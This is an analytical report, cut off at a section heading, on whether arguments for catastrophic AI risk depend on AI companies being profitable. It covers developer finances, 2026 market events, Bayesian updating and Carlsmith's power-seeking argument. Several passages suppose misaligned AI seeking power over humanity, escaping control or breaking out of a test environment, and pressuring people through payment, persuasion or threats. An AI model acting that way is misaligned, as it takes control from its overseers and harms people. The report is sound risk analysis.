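# Do Arguments for Catastrophic AI Risk Depend on AI Being Commercially Profitable?

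## The risk arguments and the business of AI

Arguments for catastrophic AI risk are reasons to think that artificial intelligence could kill, impoverish or disempower a large part of humanity. Some are about people using AI as a weapon, some are about AI escaping human control, and one group is about societies that slowly stop needing people. These arguments have developed alongside an industry that spends very large sums because it expects AI to be profitable. The research group Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

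Nobody knows whether the returns on AI will match the investment. If they don't, some arguments for catastrophic risk become weaker, because they assume that companies sell AI, and people use it, almost everywhere. Other arguments assume only that a few capable systems exist, whoever pays for them, so they could still hold if AI lost money.

### Four ways to a catastrophe

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population over a wide area but leaves recovery possible. They call it existential when humanity could never recover its full potential, as with extinction or a permanent totalitarian regime. This report uses "catastrophic" for both. Because the 10% counts everyone affected, not only those killed, their examples include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies as well as engineered pandemics.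 Unemployment on that scale would require employers to use a great deal of AI, but a pandemic could be engineered with AI that had no customers.

A threat model describes how AI could lead to catastrophe, specifying who or what acts, with which capabilities, and through which steps. Three threat models and one aggravating factor (usually discussed as a threat model too) cover most of the literature.

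In misuse, a person, group or state uses AI to do deliberate harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The AI may work exactly as its makers intended. According to Grey and Segerie, one motivated actor with AI help might do harm that used to take a team of experts and a lot of resources.

A misaligned system is an AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The worry is that a single one, if capable enough, could act on those goals despite human resistance and cause a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for cases where AI operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it.

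Racing means that developers or states take more risk, or move faster, because a rival might get there first. Grey and Segerie class it as a "risk amplifier", meaning that it makes other dangers more likely and more severe. Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces human participation in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on human work and thought, and that the incentive to look after people fades once they no longer do. The process requires neither malice nor a sudden leap in AI capability, and if it went far enough, people might be unable to secure even basic necessities.

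That last argument depends on AI being widely used. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that "result from widespread deployment" of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Their definitions of malicious use and loss of control do not include this condition, but both risks still depend on money because someone has to pay for the capable system.

### Where a developer's money comes from and where it goes

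A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Its largest cost is usually compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it uses to train, test and run models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer pays most of that before the system has any customers.

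AI developers generally raise money from investors first, by selling shares or borrowing on notes that later convert into shares, and spend it on compute and staff. Revenue comes later, from subscriptions and from businesses that pay for the amount they use. A company such as Google can also fund AI with profits from its older businesses, so it is less exposed to changes in investor confidence than a company that only does AI.

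Investors do not always control how an AI developer spends its money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file with the US regulator before selling shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. The founders' special share will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A company with this structure can choose to forgo some profit, but it still has to pay for its compute.

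That compute goes mainly to final training runs, experiments and inference. A final training run is the long calculation that produces a model for release. Inference means running a model for customers, which requires chips every time someone asks it a question.

Final training runs take a smaller share of AI developers' research compute budgets than most people suppose. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the research compute budgets that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed on the stock exchange. They estimated the training cost of each released model from the number of calculations and the rental price of the chips. Final runs made up an estimated 12.3% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with an earlier estimate of 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024.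 The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and models that were never released.

If most of the expense lies in finding out what works, a follower who learns from the leader should be able to skip much of it and reach the same capability for far less money. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu think three companies with wide error bars are too few to settle the question. They also point out that they measured dollars rather than calculations, and that chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run.

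The share of compute spending that goes to serving customers varies widely between firms. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, it was about 40% at Anthropic, 21% at MiniMax and 5% at Z.ai, although the Anthropic figure rests on press reports of the company's projections. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's share at less than a third for the first half of 2026.

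When customers leave, the cost of serving them falls automatically, but R&D spending depends on what the company and its backers expect to earn later. If those expectations collapsed, research could therefore shrink even while the existing product kept selling.

Under long contracts, falling revenue need not immediately reduce the compute available for research. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion, 70% of which by value Anthropic cannot cancel. Its customers, however, "can walk at any time", according to the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A developer that loses customers under such terms must still pay for the chips that served them. It could rent those chips out, as SpaceX already does with some of its capacity according to Epoch AI, or use them for research.

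AI developers expect better models to bring in more revenue, which will pay for still better models. There is some evidence for the first part of this plan. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. But if existing customers switch to each new model as it appears, this share will be high even when the new model adds no revenue. The figure does suggest that old models stop earning quickly, so a developer that quits training to save money may not keep its income for long.

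A developer can also benefit from a better model without selling it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that does the research that improves AI. This internal use requires compute and funding, but not customers for that particular model.

### Revenue, profit, capital spending and valuation

People who say that AI "makes money" or "loses money" may mean any of several quantities, which can move in opposite directions. The example below gives two years of accounts for an invented developer, in billions of dollars.

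| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Compute for serving customers | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Compute for training and experiments | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Staff and other costs | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Operating profit | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Capital spending | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Valuation | 40 | 120 |

Revenue, which is what customers pay, has tripled. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, and the loss has grown to $3.0 billion (6.0 − (2.4 + 5.0 + 1.6) = −3.0). The firm does not lose money on its customers, who paid $6.0 billion in year two for a service that took $2.4 billion of compute to run. The loss comes from the $5.0 billion spent on future models. Without that spending, the firm would make $2.0 billion, at least until a rival released something better.

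Capital spending is money spent on things that last, mainly chips and buildings. Accountants spread the cost over the years of use, so the firm pays the cash before most of the cost is deducted from profit. Suppose the $2.0 billion buys chips with a four-year life. Only $0.5 billion of it counts among year two's costs (inside the $5.0 billion for training and experiments), but the firm has already paid the full $2.0 billion. It therefore needs 3.0 − 0.5 + 2.0 = $4.5 billion from outside that year. A developer that rents its compute avoids most of this, and the capital spending appears in the accounts of the company it rents from. Tully was surprised to find that Anthropic's own capital spending was just $482 million in half a year.

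Valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, and it depends on what they expect of later years. If they pay $6 billion for 5% of the shares, they value the firm at $120 billion, twenty times its revenue, and the firm can cover the year's costs with $1.5 billion to spare. If they lose confidence and halve the valuation, the firm has to sell 10% of the company to raise the same $6 billion, even though no customer has left and the model works as well as before. If investors refuse to buy at any price, the firm has to cut spending, and the largest expense it can cut is training and experiments.

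Real accounts need the same careful reading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) says that Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. Tully, who leaves out share-based pay and some other non-cash items, calculates an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. Most of the net loss arose because the company had become more valuable, which raised the accounting value of the notes that convert into its shares.

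### Who gains when AI works

These quantities all concern the developer, but much of the case for gradual disempowerment depends instead on what the users of AI gain. Developer profit is what the companies that build and sell AI models earn after their costs. Adopter gain is what a business, government or person saves or earns by using AI, whether or not the developer profits.

Suppose an insurer pays $1,000 a month for a model to handle claims that used to take $10,000 of staff time, and the developer spends $1,200 a month running it. The insurer gains $9,000 and the developer loses $200. Then a rival offers an equally good model for $600. If the developer matches the price, its loss grows to $600 a month and the insurer's gain rises to $9,400. Competition has hurt the developer but given the insurer more reason to automate. A developer can also profit while the buyer loses, as when a company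 pays for thousands of subscriptions that its staff never use. Criminals can be adopters too, and a gang that uses AI to write ransomware has an adopter gain in the same sense as the insurer.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why AI would spread through the economy almost entirely in terms of the pressures on its adopters. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to competitors that let AI make decisions. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the compute, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers owe payroll taxes and must meet safety standards for people, but have few such duties for software. Once firms and workers expect machines to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill, which speeds up the change. These pressures all remain even if the developer sells at a loss, as long as somebody keeps supplying the models.

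If a developer runs out of money, it may withdraw its models, or a richer company may buy them and keep them running. People can keep using an open-weight model after its developer has closed, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on suitable hardware. Developers' actual or expected profit therefore generally affects whether a more capable model gets built next, while adopters' gains affect how widely people use existing models. But the two overlap, since developers can charge adopters who gain a lot from their models, and governments can pay for models that no investor would fund.

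An argument for catastrophic risk is a chain of premises, such as "developers will go on training more capable models" or "most firms will hand their decisions to AI". Lower earnings may not affect a given premise. They may make it false, if it requires money that AI no longer earns and nobody else will supply, or they may only make it less likely or delay it by some years. They may also make it more likely, as when a company short of cash has a new reason to skimp on testing. Judging whether a threat model depends on profitability therefore requires knowing which of its premises fail, weaken or strengthen if AI earns less than expected.

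## Deciding what "disappointing returns" means

AI could earn less than investors expect for several reasons, each with different consequences for risk. In a capability shortfall, models stop improving or cannot do the work buyers expected. With thin margins, models work well, but competition lowers prices, so their value goes to customers instead of developers. With slow adoption, organisations take longer than expected to use capable models. In a financing crash, investors withdraw and valuations fall, whatever the models can do. Investors might lose the same amount in all four cases, but only a capability shortfall is direct evidence that AI will not become powerful enough to be dangerous.

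### Telling the four cases apart

The economics writer Noah Smith drew similar distinctions in *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, a December 2025 post. His "virtual reality scenario" is a capability shortfall, named after a technology that Meta spent $77 billion on and hardly anybody outside gaming wanted. His "airline scenario" is about thin margins, since airlines are useful and technically advanced but make almost no profit.

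Smith's "railroad scenario" combines slow adoption with a financing crash. American railroads borrowed money faster than they could find freight to carry, and in 1873 their defaults caused a banking crisis and a long depression. The total length of track still kept growing. The Sears catalogue, which relied on the railroads, began to change American retail only in 1888. The railroads turned out to be worth more than their promoters had imagined, but by then many of their lenders had lost their money.

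DeLong thinks the airline scenario is the most likely of the three. Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook all have older businesses to protect, and he expects them to give away good-enough AI rather than let a newcomer take those businesses.

The table gives the signs one would expect in each case. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models.

| | Benchmarks | Prices and margins | Usage | Share prices |
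|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability shortfall | Scores level off, or rise without models doing more real work | Buyers will not pay extra for new models | People try AI and give it up | Fall across the industry |
| Thin margins | Scores rise, with several developers close together | Prices fall faster than costs | Grows quickly | Developers fall, while firms that use AI may rise |
| Slow adoption | Scores rise | Each customer is profitable, but there are too few | Grows slowly | Fall most for firms with debts due soon |
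| Financing crash | No change at first | No change at first | No change at first | Fall sharply, and borrowing costs jump |

If companies rarely use a model or gain nothing from it, the model may be too weak, or they may have been slow to change the way they work. A reader commenting on neuroscientist Erik Hoel's essay *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact* (The Intrinsic Perspective) recalled that businesses spent heavily on computers in the 1980s and 1990s without any visible gain in productivity. One explanation was that they had computerised their old procedures instead of redesigning them. If a few reorganised firms get a lot out of a model that does nothing for their competitors, the model's ability is probably not the obstacle.

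Falling prices can be a sign of thin margins, but they can also come from better engineering, so judging a developer's returns requires knowing its costs as well as its prices. Suppose a developer spends $1.00 to run a task and charges $1.50, keeping a third of the price. If it cuts the cost to $0.40 and lowers the price to $1.00, it keeps 60% of the price. If a rival forces the same price cut while the cost stays at $1.00, it keeps nothing.

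Revenue figures need a similar check. When revenue stops growing, customers may be buying the same amount as before, which suggests slow adoption, or they may be buying more at lower prices. They may also have switched to a competitor, in which case returns are disappointing for one company rather than for AI as a whole.

Losses are ambiguous too. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports calculations by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. He calculated an operating margin of −59% for companies that make models and applications, and 41% for companies that make chips and equipment. Slok concludes that investors, not customers, are paying for the chipmakers' profits. But a margin of −59% could result from price competition, a shortage of customers or heavy spending on future models, and we can't tell which from the margin alone.

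One case can also lead to another. Rogelberg quotes a June 2026 warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing". A developer that suffers from slow adoption or thin margins for long enough may end up in a financing crash. By then, it will be hard to tell from the share price how the trouble began.

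### Money as an input and as evidence

In October 2025 a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If the people arguing that there is an AI bubble*, asked whether a crash should change people's minds about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One contributor answered that finance matters both as an input and as evidence. Money pays for chips and researchers, so a crash could slow progress even if everyone knew the methods worked. Investors also study AI companies closely, so what they will pay is a clue to what the models can do.

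A developer's funding can change independently of the evidence about what AI can do. If interest rates rise and investors move their money into bonds, developers have less to spend, but nobody has learned anything about AI. If a developer's latest training run produces no improvement, it has strong evidence of a capability shortfall even if it has plenty of cash. Smith illustrates how older businesses protect a company such as Google with the example of a firm that makes $50 billion a year in profit, spends $40 billion on data centres, and could lose all of that $40 billion and carry on.

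As evidence, a crash matters to the extent that it is more likely when AI is stalling than when AI is advancing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that rapid progress will continue. They also think that a crash has a 30% probability if it does and a 70% probability if it does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives their new estimate after a crash:

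$$P(\text{progress} \mid \text{crash}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.18}{0.46} \approx 39\%$$

So the crash should lower their confidence considerably, from 60% to 39%, but it should not convince them that progress is over.

The cause of the crash makes a large difference. The same contributor pointed out that the bubble could burst for reasons unrelated to the models, such as export controls on rare earths or trouble at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Suppose such crashes have a 20% probability whether or not progress continues. That leaves a 10% probability of a crash over AI's own prospects if progress continues (30 − 20) and 50% if it does not (70 − 20). The table applies these probabilities to 1,000 imaginary futures.

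| | Rapid progress continues | It does not | Chance of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| No crash | 420 | 120 | 78% |
| Crash, cause unknown | 180 | 280 | 39% |
| Crash with an unrelated cause | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Crash over AI's own prospects | 60 | 200 | 23% |

Someone who learns that the crash had an unrelated cause should go back to 60%, because such a crash was equally likely either way. If the crash came from doubts about AI itself, the estimate drops to 23%. The 39% is an average of these two estimates, weighted by how often each kind of crash occurs.

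The "no crash" row illustrates another of the contributor's points, that updating has to be roughly symmetrical. Anyone who would become more sceptical after a crash has to become more confident if markets hold up, in this example going from 60% to 78%. A sceptic who would treat a crash as proof but dismisses a boom as hype is being inconsistent.

All these figures reflect the crash only as evidence. Even a crash with an unrelated cause also removes money that would have paid for research, so the forecast for later years should fall somewhat below 60%.

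### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic's accounts, AI share prices and model capabilities moved in different directions in the last months of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue was $17.0 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million.

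The company blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the bill at $5 billion. Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge and share-based pay, Anthropic had an adjusted margin of 15%, down from 19%. Revenue had grown, so adjusted profit still rose slightly from the second quarter, to about $2.5 billion.

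These accounts show some sign of thin margins. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, although revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Slow adoption fits the accounts less well, since a company short of customers would have little reason to rent extra chips at a premium. The much larger net loss is again no guide, because an accounting adjustment made up $94 billion of the $104 billion loss that Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives for the first nine months.

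OpenAI's position looked worse. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI had expected nearly 20% more, and the Journal attributed the shortfall to slowing demand from businesses and consumers. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) adds that this was roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI also reportedly cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

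Slow adoption could explain this, but Anthropic may also have taken some of OpenAI's customers. Price cuts may have contributed at the end of the period, because OpenAI calculates annualised revenue partly by projecting recent usage over a full year. If customers do the same work at a lower price, the figure drops immediately.

Share prices fell much further than one would expect from the accounts. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 47.5% of its value between October 6 and November 20, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 17.9%. By December 4, an index of chip companies was about 36% below its June record, according to Ehsan.

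Much of the bad news in those weeks had little to do with what AI can do. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left after a scandal, and the US securities regulator was investigating the company's accounting. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) links the fall of November 5 to higher interest rates, doubts about returns, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors feared would slow data centre construction. Nvidia reported strong earnings and raised its revenue forecast. Its shares rose 31% in a day when Huang returned on November 23. In B.T.'s *Nvidia- og Anthropic-aktier dykker onsdag* (2026), the Danish investment strategist Jacob Pedersen took this as a sign that emotion was driving the market more than numbers were.

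Investors did not abandon AI altogether. In the middle of the sell-off, Anthropic's initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The shares reached $115.10 on November 19, their first day of trading. By November 24 they had fallen below $83, as Reuters' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) reports, though nothing about Claude had changed in those five days. On December 4, when chip shares slumped over the news from OpenAI and Nvidia, Anthropic rose 4%.

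Anthropic's funding was therefore secure for the time being. At the end of September, before the share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, against $70 billion of commitments due within twelve months. That would not cover its total commitments of $895.4 billion, which equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips were in more trouble. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on November 5, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record.

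Capabilities rose over the same period. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 3) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test setup. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on that setup in November, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

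The results of a related contest came out on December 4, the day the chip index fell 6.4%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% on the older ARC-AGI-2 test, up from 24.03% a year before. The winning systems are open source and run offline, so at least some of this progress does not depend on continuous access to a large developer's models.

Prices were falling too. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra on a combined index of benchmarks, at a 20% lower price. A smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announced a price cut, so the two companies' leading models now both cost $8 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $40 per million output tokens.

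Matching prices suggest competition, but costs probably fell as well. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models get better results on demanding tasks while producing fewer tokens. Outsiders don't know the developers' costs for each model, so they can't tell how much of the price cuts came out of margins.

Financing therefore seems to have tightened for the more fragile companies in the autumn, with some price competition and possibly slower demand at OpenAI, but AI capabilities do not seem to have fallen short. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes David Lebovitz of JPMorgan, who said in October that markets were beginning to "differentiate between players, business models and financing approaches".

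The Bayesian example can include the benchmark scores too. Suppose scores like these had a 90% probability if rapid progress would continue and 45% if it would not, since it is quite possible for models to improve quickly just before a plateau. Someone whose probability of continued rapid progress had fallen to 39% after the crash would raise it to about 56%. These numbers are guesses, but direct measurements of what models can do will usually be better evidence about capability than share prices are.

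### Would dangerous AI have to make money?

Some people think that AI capable of causing a catastrophe would necessarily be profitable, so poor returns would show there was little to fear. Another reader of Hoel's essay wrote that if AI posed a real risk of doom, it "would also necessarily be able to do economically productive things", such as coding.

To take control of important institutions against human resistance, an AI would need to write software, carry out long plans, recover from its own mistakes and influence people. Employers pay well for all of these abilities. If companies had tried hard to use a system and found nothing it could do reliably, it would be hard to believe that the same system could outwit a government.

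But employers' gains may not reach the developer, as when the insurer's supplier had to match a rival's price. The argument therefore shows that dangerous AI would probably benefit someone who adopts it, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic would profit.

A business that earns a great deal can also disappoint investors. In *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong cites an estimate that large technology companies need $2 trillion in AI revenue by 2030 to justify their spending. If they earned half of that, AI would be one of the biggest industries in the world but still a bad investment.

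Some dangerous skills have only a small market. An attacker who wants to make a pathogen needs help with a few specialised steps, and very few legitimate customers need that help. A model might be good at those steps and mediocre at office work, so the claim that danger implies profit is weaker for misuse than for a system that escapes control through its general competence.

A developer may also keep a capable model to itself, or sell only part of what it can do. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply and pass a check. Anthropic therefore earns little from some of the model's most dangerous skills. But the example partly supports the original argument, because the model's general abilities sell very well.

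Armstrong defines a bubble as AI companies being unable to earn enough to justify the investment, and he accepts that AI could still be "completely transformational" in that case. When he wrote, in about late 2025, free open-weight models were only months behind the best commercial ones, which limited what developers could charge. But he also argues that if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, were a quick path to AGI, there would certainly be no bubble, so a bubble would mean that they are not the path to AGI.

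These two claims are compatible only if AGI would not face the competition that keeps other AI cheap. That might happen if a few months' lead were enough to create a lasting advantage, but Armstrong does not show that it would be. If rivals could copy AGI as quickly as they copy today's models, its inventor could go bankrupt while everyone else used it.

Timing is also a problem for his inference. One commenter on the post expected AGI in about ten years, built mostly on LLMs, and expected investors who had counted on three to five years to become disillusioned along the way. A crash in that period would show that LLMs were not a quick path to AGI, but they could still lead there. Armstrong's more direct evidence was that LLMs were improving only slowly outside coding and kept making things up. That evidence does bear on whether capabilities fell short, but the results of autumn 2026 count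 against a shortfall.

In mid-2024, Hoel argued that humanity was accepting an existential risk from AI and getting next to nothing for it, which he called a bad trade. He reasoned that intelligence made humans the dominant species, so creating something equally intelligent is dangerous in the long run, perhaps a hundred years from now. Economic statistics at the time showed almost no benefit from AI. He was less concerned with whether poor returns make AI safe.

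Hoel argues that people have begun a process that may end in catastrophe, and that the benefits which might excuse it have not appeared. His reader's objection does not really answer this, because Hoel did not claim that the AI of 2024 was both useless and deadly. But whether the trade is bad depends on what everyone gains from AI, not on what developers earn. With thin margins, investors could lose their money while users gained enormously. A capability shortfall would deprive users of the benefits too, but would also reduce the risk, at least until somebody found a better method.

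### The view that the bubble is the real danger

Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, a research group that opposes corporate monopolies, thinks talk of catastrophe distracts from a more ordinary danger. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, published on the Law and Political Economy Project's blog, he predicts a crisis caused by people overestimating AI. He writes that the eight most valuable American companies, all technology firms deeply invested in AI, make up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500 share index. Large technology companies were expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, increasingly with borrowed money, and many data-centre loans fall due within a few years. A crash would hurt millions of people who own shares through their pensions or would lose their jobs in the recession.

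This financial argument can hold even if AI is useful, and the events of November made it look stronger. It is also a reasonable complaint about priorities, since legislators who spend their time on superintelligence have less time for private credit. But a financial danger does not rule out a technological one. To dismiss catastrophic risk, Scherer needs his separate claim that LLMs cannot become reliable.

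He makes that claim because the models predict text without regard to whether it is true, which he thinks makes their errors permanent. He also cites a 2025 study in which AI made programmers 19% slower, but models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic reports that its new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it out so that a computer can check every step. Text that merely sounded plausible would fail such a check, so models can now be reliable on some very hard problems, however they produce their answers.

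Scherer thinks a crash could well come even if AI eventually transforms the economy, because the loans may fall due before the revenue arrives. In that case, a crash is not much more likely if AI stalls than if it succeeds, so his argument about debt weakens the support a crash would give to his view of the technology. In the Bayesian example, raising the probability of a crash under continued progress from 30% to 60%, while leaving the probability under a stall at 70%, increases the probability of continued progress after a crash from 39% to 56%.

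## Finding the premises that depend on money

Many arguments for catastrophic risk are stories that leave the role of money implicit. One example is that companies will compete to build ever more capable AI until one system escapes. That story makes at least four claims: somebody trains a very capable system, several companies are trying to train one, they benefit from being ahead, and the system gets out of its developer's control. The first step in testing such an argument is to write out its claims as numbered premises.

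The next step is to mark what each premise requires. A premise may require a trained system, wide use (many people and organisations relying on AI), a reward for being first (without which nobody would hurry), or continued spending on research and compute. Some require several of these, and a premise such as "human extinction would be terrible" requires none.

The next step is to suppose that no developer ever makes a profit and a state or wealthy patron pays for the work instead, and then check which premises still hold. This separates profit from spending, which usually rise and fall together. Any premise that fails depends on profit or on something that comes with it, such as paying customers. The others may still depend on spending, which can be tested by supposing that the patron stops paying too.

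Supposing such a patron does not show that one exists. A large state could spend about $50 billion a year, the amount OpenAI committed to computing for 2026, but few private fortunes would last long at that rate. The supposition also leaves out the case where the models cannot do the work, since a patron would get the same poor models as everyone else.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the argument about misaligned systems in a form that suits this test. It concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power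 over people.

His argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | What it requires | If a patron pays and nobody profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and "financially feasible" | 65% | Continued spending | Holds if the patron can afford it |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Someone who wants what they can do | Holds if the patron wants power, security or knowledge |
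| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | A trained system | Holds |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | A trained system in use | Weaker if one careful patron has the only systems |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Very capable systems, helped by wide use | Weaker if the economy still runs on human labour |
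| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None of the four | Holds |

Multiplying the probabilities gives his overall estimate:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5.1\%$$

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. In late 2025, when he left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. He did not say by when. Both estimates give only a total, so the 2021 numbers are the ones to use to see how much each premise contributes.

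Philosophers have mostly criticized premises of the argument that have little to do with money. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the third and fourth premises. He accepts that power would help an AI achieve many different goals, but denies that the AI would therefore pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. This objection does not depend on whether AI companies are profitable.

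### What the first two premises mean

Something is financially feasible, in the ordinary sense, if somebody can afford to build it, even if it never earns back its cost. Governments paid for the Large Hadron Collider without expecting to sell anything it produced. The first premise therefore passes the patron test. It still depends on spending, because research has to make APS systems possible and affordable to somebody, but profit matters only as one source of that money.

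For his second premise, Carlsmith assumes that there are strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities in general, even though this looks like the premise about profit. He puts 80% on this automation involving systems that plan and are strategically aware. The remaining 20% mainly covers the possibility that specialised tools without these properties could do the same work.

He also uses "incentive" broadly. If people will pay for tables and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood, he says there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones. Similarly, there could be an incentive to build APS systems if they were the easiest kind of capable AI to train, even though nobody particularly wanted an AI with plans of its own.

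Thin profit margins do not make a system less useful, so they are no reason to lower the 80%. The estimate should fall if narrow tools turned out to be able to do everything, even if the companies selling them made fortunes. A disappointing market would most weaken the background assumption that somebody strongly wants advanced automation, and Carlsmith does not assign a probability to that assumption.

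Events since 2021 have made it look more likely that planning is useful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering. An agent that works through a long programming task has to make and revise plans, although it may not have all three of Carlsmith's properties.

"Deploy" has a broad meaning too. Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it leaves the laboratory or testing environment and gains influence in the real world, even if it acts only through people who follow its instructions. A defence ministry that takes strategic advice from its own model has deployed it without selling anything, and so has a developer that lets a model run its research. Carlsmith also considers "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of a test environment.

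The fourth and fifth premises depend partly on how many people use such systems. Carlsmith gives the fourth 65%, partly because he expects many actors, some of them careless. A single cautious patron would make that premise less likely, but several rival states might not. For the fifth, he notes that a power-seeking AI might find it easier to exploit automated infrastructure than infrastructure that needs human workers. Widespread automation would help such an AI, though the AI might also get people to work for it by paying, persuading or threatening them.

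### Motives other than profit

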